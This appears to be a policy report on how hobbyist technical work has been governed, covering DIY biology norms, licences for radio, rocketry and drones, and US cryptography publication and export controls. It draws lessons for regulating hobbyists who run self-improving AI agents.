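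The board then had to decide whether projects would need its permission. Landrain and several colleagues had argued years earlier that DIY biology needed a "binding" way to handle safety, as *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* recounts. Most of the board preferred to give advice. Some members thought compulsory review would drive people away, and others doubted they had any right to impose it. They also worried about being liable if a project they approved hurt someone, and liability would have made it harder to recruit outside experts. The power to exclude people therefore stayed with JOGL's managers.

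Wexler and colleagues asked 12 project leaders and members about the guidelines. Nine knew of them, and eight of those had received one of JOGL's small grants, which required applicants to tick a box agreeing to follow the guidelines. The three who had not heard of the guidelines had no grant. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many of these people learned of the community's rules through a funding condition. None of the 12 mentioned using the guidelines, though in some cases the guidelines didn't apply because the project was software or teaching.

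JOGL did turn one group away. In late 2020 RaDVaC, which had published instructions for making a COVID-19 vaccine and taking it yourself, asked about joining. The biosafety board had been inactive for months, so JOGL's managers and two of its members discussed the request on an informal call. RaDVaC then stopped posting on JOGL. People involved disagree about how firmly JOGL refused, though two of them thought the guidelines had made it easier to say no. RaDVaC lost a platform and some potential collaborators, but anyone could still follow the instructions on its own website.

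### The FBI

The FBI had some trust to rebuild when it began its outreach to amateur biologists in 2009. In 2004 it had investigated Steven Kurtz, an artist who had a DNA-copying machine and some harmless bacteria at home. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case four years later. Zimmer (2009), in *The Worry of Biohacking*, called this the one time somebody "actually got arrested and charged with biohacking".

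The FBI held conferences with DIY biologists in 2011 and 2012. At the second, in Walnut Creek, California, agents said they worked for the "new FBI" and not the old one (Scroggins, in *DIYbio and the "New FBI"*). The FBI paid for people to attend. Few amateur groups could have afforded to do that, so the conference gave them a rare chance to meet each other. By 2013 most directors of American community labs had a contact at the bureau.

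Many Americans accepted the arrangement, probably because the FBI did not ask them to register or to stop any experiments. An agent who had seen a community lab was also less likely to mistake a harmless one for a weapons lab, and lab directors knew whom to call if a member worried them. Edward You, who worked on biological threats at the FBI, said in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that the bureau had been engaging with these labs.

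Europeans were less willing. They remained sceptical about what American law enforcement wanted (Wolinsky, 2016, *The FBI and biohackers*). They also had less to gain, because the FBI could not promise how a British or German regulator would treat a lab.

Nobody knows whether the FBI's relationship with American DIY biologists would survive a serious incident. Palmer, a researcher who had been asking the FBI about its work with iGEM, told Vice that no "triggering event" had yet tested it. After an accident, the agents whom lab directors had welcomed as advisers might treat those directors as witnesses or suspects.

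### People the norms did not stop

Josiah Zayner, who has a doctorate in biophysics, founded The Odin, a company that sells gene-editing kits for use at home. In 2017 he publicly injected himself with DNA intended to make his muscles grow. Canadian DIY biologists kept bringing him up in interviews with Eireiner, although she hadn't asked about him. They wanted her to know that he was not one of them. (She describes the injection as a herpes treatment, apparently confusing him with Aaron Traywick, another American, who injected himself with one on stage in 2018.)

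Their disapproval had little effect, since Zayner had his own company, customers and audience. Officials had more power over him, but mainly as a seller. In 2017 German officials found disease-causing bacteria in some of The Odin's kits. In November 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration said it was illegal to sell gene therapies, or kits for making them, for people to use on themselves. California's consumer affairs department investigated Zayner in 2019 for practising medicine without a licence and closed the case without charges. Since 2020 a California law has required sellers of gene therapy kits to state that the kits are not for self-administration. None of the American measures made it a crime for people to inject themselves with something they had made.

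The norms also gave little guidance on a project that many people in the movement admired. In 2013 a Californian group raised almost $500,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to make a glowing plant, and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. Federal rules did not cover the seeds because the group planned to insert the genes with a gene gun (which fires DNA-coated particles into cells) rather than a regulated bacterium. "Respect the environment" is too vague to settle whether posting thousands of packets of these seeds is acceptable. Kickstarter later settled the question for its own site by banning genetically modified organisms as rewards. The group never delivered the plants, which were much harder to make than it had expected.

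A community lab can refuse to admit someone, keep materials out, reject an experiment or end a membership. A member who is expelled loses the equipment, the waste disposal and the people who can help when an experiment fails. The directors can also phone their contact at the FBI. These penalties matter to a beginner, though cheaper equipment weakens them. In 2013 a professional machine for copying DNA cost more than $2,000, while amateurs had designed a $600 kit version.

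None of this affects someone who works alone, because she has no membership to lose and the lab may not know she exists. One of JOGL's biosafety advisers said the community is just the people who say they belong to it, so "there's no way to keep people out". Some Canadian DIY biologists reply that hardly anyone succeeds without the community's help. That may be true of beginners, but a trained biologist like Zayner can manage without that help.

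### What oversight they would accept

In Grushkin and colleagues' survey, 75% of respondents opposed any additional government oversight at the time, but only 57% opposed it in the future. Of the other 43%, some thought the government should treat DIY biology like any other laboratory work, some preferred rules on organisms and equipment to rules on people, and some wanted oversight to depend on the technology. One respondent would have supported new rules if it became possible to synthesise the poliovirus genome at home.

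The 35 people interviewed at two conferences in autumn 2019 wanted oversight to be voluntary and advisory, and wanted their own communities to design it. Most were open to outside experts who respected their independence. Many said they wanted to comply with existing regulations, though some could not work out what these required. Wexler and colleagues, who cite this research, note that participants were "especially opposed to mandatory, rule-based oversight mechanisms". Ethics was on the programme at both conferences, so people who never think about the subject were probably underrepresented.

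The two sets of findings are compatible, because someone can dislike compulsory review and still accept a ban on keeping a dangerous organism. But the interviewees preferred advice that people are free to ignore, and such advice would not have stopped Zayner.

### Did the norms work, or did amateurs lack the ability?

No outbreak or attack is known to have come from DIY biology, and its supporters give the community much of the credit. *DIYbio* (Kuiken) describes citizen scientists as good at policing themselves, and *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (Sundaram, 2021) complains that debates about regulation tend to ignore how much self-regulation already exists. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* concludes that the present framework, which relies heavily on self-regulation, appears adequate for now.

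Bobe offered another explanation when he told the *New York Times* in 2012 that people "overestimate our technological abilities and underestimate our ethics". If amateurs couldn't have made anything dangerous, their good record is little evidence of how well their norms work. Grushkin and colleagues themselves wrote that developing a new pathogen would take the skills of a seasoned virologist and access to pathogens. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* notes that amateurs struggle even with simple experiments because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions leave out. On JOGL, most projects never reached a stage where biosafety mattered, and experienced biologists led several of those that did.

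Lack of ability cannot be the whole explanation, though. More than a quarter of the 2013 respondents also worked in professional laboratories, and some of them presumably had the skill to do something reckless. But they also had careers to protect and employers with their own rules, and very few people at any skill level want to start an epidemic, so their restraint isn't clear evidence that the community's norms worked either.

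Most likely, the norms prevented some small accidents, such as spills and careless disposal of waste, while a lack of skill, materials and motive prevented disasters. Some direct evidence supports the first claim, since members objected to the swabs and labs screen projects. The second is mostly inferred from what amateurs could do in 2013.

Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

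- Community labs could record the projects they reject and find out what the applicants did next. If most gave up or made their experiments safer, the norms matter, but if most carried on at home without causing harm, the labs were probably rejecting things that weren't very dangerous.
- Researchers could compare accident rates in community labs with those among people who do the same experiments at home and have similar training. This would need a confidential way for people working alone to report accidents.
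- Repeated surveys could show whether accidents become more common as amateurs become more capable. If they stay rare, the norms look more effective.

Grushkin and colleagues proposed that policymakers and DIY biologists agree in advance on benchmarks for additional oversight, based on the state of the technology, amateurs' access to it and the size of the community. They thought home synthesis of long stretches of DNA might be a turning point, since amateurs were still ordering their DNA from companies. No government appears to have adopted such benchmarks.

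Open-source AI communities have codes and gatekeepers, but no shared workspace like a community lab. Many software projects have a code of conduct, though it usually covers how contributors treat each other, not what they build. Some model licences ban harmful uses, but the developer may never learn of a breach. The main gatekeepers are websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which can remove a project but not the copies people have made. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive message board, but people had already downloaded it. Karpathy can likewise reject a change to his own version of autoresearch, but he can't control the thousands of forks. A platform that gave hobbyists free computing could attach safety rules to it, much as JOGL did with its grants, but someone with a gaming card wouldn't need it. AI hobbyists also depend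 less on a community to teach them, since a coding agent can supply much of the skill. If DIY biology stayed safe because hobbyists lacked ability, AI hobbyists' work will have less of that protection.

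## Licensing hobbyists through examinations and associations

A DIY biologist who loses her place in a community lab can usually keep working legally at home. If a licence is compulsory, even a person who works alone can lose the right to continue. Americans have tried licences, or something close to them, in amateur radio, high-power rocketry and model aircraft.

### Amateur radio

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues amateur radio licences in three classes. The entry-level Technician licence requires a 35-question exam on basic radio theory, FCC rules and operating practice. According to OpenDataUSA's *FCC Amateur Radio*, Technicians can use all amateur frequencies above 30 MHz, which suit local and regional contacts, but have limited access to the lower frequencies that carry signals over long distances. The General exam opens most of those lower frequencies, and the Amateur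 Extra exam opens the rest.

There were 735,304 licence holders on 10 April 2026, according to *FCC License Counts* (2026) from the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association of radio amateurs. They included 361,436 Technicians, 184,911 Generals and 157,889 Extras. The rest held one of two older classes of licence that the FCC no longer issues.

Volunteers have run the amateur radio exams since the 1980s, when the FCC handed them over to save money. ARRL's volunteers held 7,216 exam sessions in 2014, and more than 33,000 Americans got their first licence that year, according to ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Numbers Reach an All Time High*. The questions and answers are public, so candidates can memorise them, and the exam mainly keeps out people who won't spend a few evenings studying.

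Volunteers also listen for violations. The FCC proposed this arrangement after closing several regional offices and cutting its field staff, according to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*. ARRL recruits and trains the volunteers under an agreement published by the FCC (2019). The FCC gives their cases priority over ordinary complaints.

Most cases end with a letter. In January 2021 the monitors reported 4,439 hours of listening, and the programme's coordinator sent 11 advisory notices. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) describes these notices as attempts to settle a problem before the FCC gets involved. Five of the operators had used frequencies that their class of licence did not cover. After a contest that March, 21 operators in 14 states received notices because their signals had strayed just outside the permitted band. Monitors can usually identify these operators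 because amateurs must announce, at least every ten minutes, the call sign that the FCC assigns with their licence.

The FCC can also hold up a licence renewal, as it did in early 2021 while it reviewed claims that a man in Quakertown, Pennsylvania, had repeatedly transmitted obscenities and failed to identify himself (ARRL's *March 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021)). He withdrew his renewal application and so lost the right to transmit (ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021)), without the FCC having to fine him or take him to court.

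Fines are for more serious cases. The largest on an amateur is $34,000, according to ARRL's *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee* (2025). In July 2021 Jason Frawley, a licensed amateur in Idaho, transmitted on a frequency that firefighters were using to direct aircraft over a 1,000-acre wildfire, to warn them of hazards at a radio site. The fire's operations chief had to leave the scene and drive to a nearby airstrip to tell him to stop. FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025) divides the fine into $10,000 for each of two days of unauthorised transmission and $7,000 for each of two days of interference. Frawley argued that he had meant to help and had transmitted for less than a minute in total, but the FCC rejected both arguments.

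Collecting such a fine may be difficult. The Supreme Court held in June 2026 that an FCC fine is not binding until the government wins a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Until then, the person can refuse to pay without owing interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against him in other proceedings. An amateur who cares about the hobby may therefore have more to fear from losing his licence than from a fine. That threat does not deter pirate broadcasters, who never had a licence. The FCC can fine them up to about $2.45 million, and in fiscal year 2025 it issued six fines for pirate broadcasting and proposed ten more.

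Nobody seems to have measured what share of amateurs follow the rules. The monitors found few problems relative to the hours they spent listening, but they presumably missed many short or local transmissions. They have a selfish reason to keep listening, because amateurs share a limited set of frequencies and one person's bad behaviour can disrupt everyone else's use of them.

The licence has not closed the hobby to newcomers, though it may be putting some off. ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019) counted 755,430 licensees, including 31,576 new ones in 2018. By April 2026 the total had fallen by about 20,000. The number of Technicians had fallen by nearly 23,000, partly because some had passed the next exam, while the two higher classes had both grown. In a blog post, *The Case of The Shrinking Technicians*, a hobbyist suggests that the FCC's $35 application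 fee, introduced in 2022, deters people with only a casual interest, but admits to having no data.

### High-power rocketry

Two private associations, the National Association of Rocketry and the Tripoli Rocketry Association, issue the certificates that American rocket hobbyists need for large motors. The government does not issue them. Small model rockets need no certificate. Larger rockets require one of three levels, depending on the motor's total impulse (its thrust added up over the burn). For Level 1, a member builds a rocket, flies it on a motor of the right size and recovers it in good condition while a qualified member watches. Level 2 adds a written test. For Level 3, experienced members review the design before the flight.

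The certificate became more important when people outside the associations began to ask for it. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body that writes model safety codes, has a high-power rocketry code that lets only certified adults buy or use the motors. This rule becomes law in states that adopt the code. Dealers check the certificate before selling a motor. The associations also insure launches that follow their safety rules, and landowners who lend a field usually want that insurance. A flyer without a certificate therefore has trouble buying a motor or finding a place to launch.

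The federal government had its own controls. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had listed the usual fuel in these motors, ammonium perchlorate composite propellant, as an explosive since 1971. ATF exempted motors with no more than 62.5 grams of propellant, but high-power rockets generally use more, so their owners faced federal permits, background checks and storage rules. Hal Ellis, president of a club in Tulsa, told News On 6 (2009) that the classification had badly hurt the hobby.

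The dispute began in 1994, when a manufacturer asked ATF how it would regulate the business and ATF replied that the propellant was an explosive. The two associations sued in 2000. They had about 9,000 members, according to the case summary *Tripoli Rocketry Assoc., Inc. v. United States Bureau Of Alcohol, Tobacco*.

ATF argued that the propellant was an explosive under the statute because it deflagrates, which roughly means that it burns very fast. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, found that ATF had never given a "clear and coherent explanation" or said what standard it was using. ATF reconsidered and reached the same conclusion eight months later, this time with a burn-rate threshold. The associations then pointed to evidence that the propellant can burn more slowly than that threshold.

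The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009) records that ATF dismissed this evidence without giving a reason. The judge struck down the classification rather than leave it in place while ATF tried again, because the hobbyists had waited nine years and he saw no serious threat to public safety. ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) announced the ruling to the trade that July, and ATF later took the propellant off its list.

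The private certificate survived the ruling because dealers, insurers and state fire codes required it independently of the regulator. The case also shows that an association with enough power to discipline its members can sue. Such lawsuits are inconvenient for regulators, but this one exposed a rule that the regulator couldn't justify. An AI agency could face the same kind of lawsuit if it called certain self-improving agents dangerous without publishing a standard, or ignored tests that contradicted its standard.

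### Model aircraft and drones

Model aircraft flyers governed themselves for decades. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, founded in 1936, wrote a safety code, insured its members and supported the clubs that ran most flying fields. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered only voluntary standards. From 2007 it claimed authority over commercial drones but left hobbyists alone, according to the law firm Benesch.

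In 2012 Congress put this arrangement into law. It barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the owner flew it for fun and followed the safety guidelines of a national community organisation, which in practice meant the Academy.

A beginner with a traditional model aeroplane had to build it, find somewhere to fly it and learn not to crash it, and a club was the easiest place to get help with all three. But the camera drones that became popular from about 2013 came ready to fly and held themselves steady in the air. A buyer could take one to the nearest park without meeting another hobbyist or hearing of the Academy's safety code. Self-regulation had depended on newcomers coming to the clubs, which they did because the hobby was difficult.

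The FAA responded in December 2015 with a rule requiring owners of drones and model aircraft weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register, pay $5 and put a registration number on the aircraft. People who failed to register risked up to three years in prison (Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*). About 760,000 hobbyists registered in the next 17 months (Kelley Drye's *That Won’t Fly*). The Academy had around 195,000 members at the time, so even if every member registered, most registrants belonged to no national association.

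John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, argued that the 2012 law barred the FAA's registration rule. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017). The FAA had argued that registration would improve safety, which was the purpose of the 2012 law. The court answered that Congress could change the law if it wanted to, but that judges "must follow the statute as written", as quoted by Lawfare, a legal news site.

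Congress did change it. It restored registration within seven months, as a later opinion by the D.C. Circuit (2018) mentions, and in 2018 it repealed the ban on rules for hobbyists. A recreational flyer now has three main duties:

- **Test.** She takes a free online safety test and carries the certificate. Nobody can fail, because the test lets people correct their wrong answers.
- **Registration.** She pays $5 every three years, and one number covers all her aircraft. Those of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less are exempt, and manufacturers now sell drones that weigh 249 grams.
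- **Remote identification.** Since March 2024 the FAA has enforced a rule that any drone needing registration must broadcast an identifying number, its own position and that of its operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick this up, though only officials can match the number to a name.

The law still gives associations a role. Flyers don't need the broadcast equipment at sites the FAA has approved for flying without it, and recognised hobby organisations and schools can apply for that approval. This gives people a practical reason to join a club.

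Nobody has a reliable compliance rate for any of the three duties. The 760,000 registrations can't be converted into one because nobody knows how many people owned a drone heavy enough to need registering. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that many police forces knew little about remote identification. A flyer who ignored the rule would probably not have been caught.

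### Why some licences held

Four conditions seem to explain why people bother with a licence: it gives them access to something they want, a supplier or site checks it, other people can see violations, and an association has members who would lose something by leaving or being expelled.

| Condition | Amateur radio | High-power rocketry | Drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | More frequencies with each exam | Larger motors, insured launches | Little beyond flying legally |
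| Check by a supplier or site | Weak: shops sell radios to anyone | Strong: dealers and launch organisers ask | Weak: shops sell drones to anyone |
| Visible violations | Anyone with a receiver can hear them | Everyone at the launch can see them | Bystanders see the drone but rarely the pilot |
| Association | Useful, but most licensees are not members | Issues the certificate itself | Most newcomers never joined |

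Rocketry meets all four conditions. Amateur radio works without a check at the shop because illegal transmissions are easy to hear. It also works with a fairly small association: ARRL had 137,114 members at the end of 2024, according to the blog EI7GL (2025), which is less than a fifth of the number of licensees. ARRL mainly supplies trained volunteers, and the threat of enforcement comes from the FCC.

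A licence doesn't need to meet all four conditions, but one that meets none of them well will depend on goodwill. The rules for drones came close to that in 2015. Remote identification was an attempt to better meet the third condition by making each aircraft broadcast its identity, much as radio amateurs announce their call signs.

Three hobbies are too few to show which condition matters most. They also differ in other ways, such as the age of the hobby and the cost of the equipment.

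### Licensing people who work on AI

Most proposals for AI licences concern companies or models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for companies.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has proposed requiring AI engineers to hold a licence before building commercial products, as doctors must before treating patients. The profession would write its own technical standards and discipline its members. Sharma wants to move control over design from companies to engineers who owe a duty to the public. Her proposal would leave out hobbyists and any academic who isn't building a commercial product. There seems to be no well-known proposal to certify AI hobby groups.

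Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing the development of powerful models would be neither feasible nor effective. They expected enforcement to become harder as training became cheaper, and thought licensing would concentrate the industry. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, similarly warned that restrictions would favour the companies that already had the strongest models. These critics were writing about large models, but the argument about enforcement applies even more strongly to a $150 experiment. The worry about concentration depends on how hard the licence is to get.

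An earlier attempt to license individuals in software failed. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, opposed such licences as premature. A national exam followed in 2013, but the body that ran it dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. Almost no programming job required the licence, so programmers had little reason to sit the exam.

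An AI licence would have the same problem unless it unlocked something. There are two plausible candidates.

- **Rented chips.** A cloud provider could ask for a licence before renting out more than a set number of data-centre chips. This would reach someone who wants to run a fine-tuning loop on eight H100s for a weekend. It would not reach anyone running autoresearch on a graphics card at home.
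- **The strongest models.** A company could ask for a licence before letting a customer use its best model in an agent that rewrites its own code. This would reach projects like Fu and colleagues', which bought access to OpenAI's model. But Liu and colleagues got their large gains with an open-weight model, which needs nobody's permission to run.

Both would work like a rocket dealer's check, and cloud providers could add such a check to any identity checks they already make. The benefit would be greatest for people who need a lot of computing power for a short time and can't afford to buy the hardware. It would shrink as open-weight models and home hardware improved.

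Violations would be much harder to detect than in any of the three hobbies. A self-improving agent on a home computer makes no noise and doesn't interfere with other people's computers. Some owners might publish their code, but officials would then find mainly the people who were proud of their work and thought it legal. AI hobbyists also lack the radio amateurs' selfish reason to police each other. A bad radio operator ruins a frequency that other amateurs want to use, whereas a reckless AI experiment doesn't harm other hobbyists unless it causes an accident or brings new restrictions on everybody.

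There is also no association to build on. Most of the people who starred autoresearch have probably never spoken to each other. They are more like the drone buyers of 2015 than the rocket flyers, and coding agents let them start alone, much as stabilising electronics did for the drone buyers. In 2012 Congress wrongly assumed that hobbyists would keep joining the organisation whose rules it relied on. A government that recognised an AI association today would need to give people a reason to join, such as cheap computing, insurance or access to a restricted model.

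It is also unclear what an AI exam should test. The radio exam covers settled physics and published rules. Self-improving agents have no comparable body of agreed safe practice, so an early exam would mostly test whether candidates had read the law. That could still be useful, because a licensed person would find it harder to claim ignorance of it. Testing technical skill would be less useful, since Conitzer needed almost none to have an AI train a model for him.

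The harm from excluding newcomers depends on how demanding the licence is. A free online test like the one for drones would exclude almost nobody and would not stop anybody dangerous. An exam with fees, a supervised session and an identity check would turn away some students, people without the right documents and people who only wanted to try the research once. Some of them would have gone on to do useful work, including safety research, which needs people outside the companies to test strong models. Others would switch to open-weight models and carry on unlicensed, and the government would know less about them than before.

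Rocketry handles this best, by letting beginners fly small motors without a certificate and setting stricter requirements for larger ones. An AI version could exempt home computers, require a short test for renting a modest number of chips, and have experienced people review plans for bigger runs, which would burden newcomers very little. But computing power is a worse guide to danger than motor size, and a search for better training methods on tiny models could require no licence.

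## Restricting publication and export: cryptography

The US government has tried to limit what researchers may publish and send abroad, most persistently in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. It had little success with academics and hobbyists but much more with software companies.

### Reviewing papers before publication

Until the 1970s the most advanced American cryptography belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of a new kind of cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The NSA acknowledged that they had used no classified material but regarded their technique as classified anyway, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes.

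In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on similar work. He warned that the institute and its authors could face prosecution under the arms export laws. Those laws covered technical information about encryption, and foreigners could read a journal or attend a talk, so publishing a paper might count as exporting a weapon. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

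Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal and that the university would defend him in court, but that it could not pay a fine or go to jail for him if he lost. He also advised against letting two graduate students present their own papers, because they weren't employees and Stanford might have trouble justifying their legal bills. So in October the students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action.

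The Justice Department privately thought Meyer was wrong about the law. In a May 1978 memo, its lawyers concluded that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint when they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own ideas about cryptography. But the memo was not binding, and the threat of prosecution could still deter a cautious conference organiser. Pierce (1984) reports in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that in August 1982 officials used the same rules to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego.

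The NSA also tried to control cryptography research through grants. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund such research. The National Science Foundation's lawyers found no basis for this, but two years later the foundation agreed to send the NSA relevant proposals for comment. The NSA approved one from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who used the money to help develop RSA, a system that now protects most encrypted internet traffic. According to the NSA's internal history, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Anyone who screens AI proposals would have the same difficulty, since researchers often don't know what they will find.

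By 1980 the NSA was watching more closely. It objected to new proposals from Rivest and his RSA co-inventor Leonard Adleman and suggested that they discuss funding with the NSA instead. Adleman feared that his work would be classified. The foundation funded both men, but it required Adleman to report any results that might need classifying and to withhold them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different wording for Rivest.

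The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, also wanted a law restricting cryptography research, but Congress had no interest in one. He then asked the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, to convene a study group. The group rejected compulsory review, and in 1981 it proposed a voluntary scheme:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and announces which research areas it wants to see.
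2. An author working in one of them sends the manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returns it promptly and explains any changes or delays it wants, as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal can ignore the result.

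By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under these procedures. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and Wallerstein says everyone was satisfied with how those cases were resolved. Nobody seems to have published a later total. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) records only "a few requests for changes" and no apparent long-term harm to academic research.

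Accounts differ on how many researchers took part. Pierce cites a description of the scheme as "all but officially ignored" by the people it was meant for. But the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 papers is a respectable number. MIT already routinely sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA, and may have supplied a good share of the 46.

Accounts also differ on when the scheme ended. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, while Inman recalled that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Both may be right if researchers stopped sending papers and nobody formally abolished the procedure. The scheme was weak from the start because authors often circulated their results before the NSA could respond. In 1977 the inventors of RSA had offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped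 envelope, and received 7,000 requests.

Wallerstein thought the scheme depended on conditions that other fields lacked. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and an agency that understood their papers because it used cryptography itself. Worrying papers were also rare. AI self-improvement research has many more participants, and they can post a paper and its code online the same day. A voluntary scheme might still work for a very short list of topics. During the Second World War, American journalists generally complied with a narrow code listing the kinds of military information to leave out, though wartime patriotism presumably helped too. Pierce says vaguer voluntary schemes in 1917 and 1954 largely failed.

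### Encryption software as a munition

The government had stronger powers over exported software. In the mid-1990s, most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the US Munitions List, along with weapons, and needed a State Department licence for export. The NSA advised on licensing decisions.

A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying values on about 120 computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

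In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. It reached the internet and soon spread abroad. In 1993 US customs officials began a criminal investigation into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people in many countries were using PGP, and convicting Zimmermann could not have reversed its spread.

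The controls did not cover printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan. Two years later, volunteers in Europe rebuilt a newer version of the program by scanning thousands of printed pages that had been legally exported from the United States.

### Three lawsuits

Phil Karn, an American engineer, challenged the rules for treating printed and electronic code differently. He asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that contained source code, and the department said yes. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department said it was a munition. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed his lawsuit. The judge held that courts could not review the decision to list the disk, and that even if the code was speech, the rule was constitutional because the government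 was regulating the code for what it could do, not for the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the rules had changed, but Karn never won a ruling against them.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method as source code and in a paper, but the State Department refused permission. The trial judge held that source code is speech, and that requiring permission to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed on narrower grounds. It protected source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, but declined to decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that the computer runs, was also protected.

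But the Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The larger group never ruled, because the government loosened the rules and let Bernstein publish. EFF, the digital rights group that represented him, calls the case a "landmark legal victory". In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) points out that the withdrawn opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

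The surviving opinion comes from the case of Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. He lost at trial in 1998. In April 2000 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which communicates to musicians even though most people can't read it. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back so that the trial judge could weigh the government's interest in national security against Junger's right to publish.

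Three months earlier, the Commerce Department, which by then administered most encryption controls, had changed its rules to let anyone publish encryption source code online without permission, provided they told the government where it was. The new rules also let companies sell ordinary consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

EFF explains that publishers met the new duty by emailing the Commerce Department and the NSA either a web address or a copy of the code. Since 2021 the duty has applied only to published code with non-standard cryptography, roughly meaning methods that no standards body has adopted and nobody has published elsewhere. EFF considers the requirement pointless and possibly unconstitutional, but it takes very little effort to meet and gives the NSA a list of programs to examine. AI hobbyists would probably accept a similar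 email requirement more readily than a licensing requirement, although officials would learn nothing from it about code that people keep to themselves.

### What the controls achieved

If the controls were meant to keep strong encryption inside the United States, they failed. The code was abroad by 1991, and anyone could copy it.

The export rules had far more effect on commercial products. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Some companies shipped the weak version everywhere because maintaining one product was simpler, so the rules reduced security inside the United States too. According to the National Academies, licensing decisions influenced which cryptography was available on the international market, and license applications gave the government detailed knowledge of the products.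 The weak encryption also remained in use after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that many browsers and websites still supported export-strength encryption from the 1990s, and that attackers could trick them into using it.

The NSA probably gained something from this delay. Inman said that the researchers' ideas caught on much more slowly than he had expected, so less foreign traffic was encrypted and the damage to national security was smaller than he had feared. He attributed this to a lack of demand outside governments and did not credit the export rules. By 2014 he had also changed his priorities. After seeing foreign spies steal parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, he said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect American companies.

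The PGP and Netscape cases differ mostly in what Zimmermann and the company each had to lose. A software company needs foreign customers and keeps selling new versions, so the government can withhold export permission again next year. It also has lawyers who will advise against a fight over one feature. Zimmermann had to release his program only once, and copies then spread without his help. Academics had another advantage in the support of newspapers. Hellman recalled that on freedom of publication "the press was all on our side".

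The restrictions did harm individuals. Zimmermann spent three years under investigation, and Hellman's students gave up presenting their own work. Making an example of someone may frighten others out of publishing. But to stop a particular program from spreading, a government would have to act before its first release, because prosecution can't recall copies that are already out.

### The AI models that a letter could switch off

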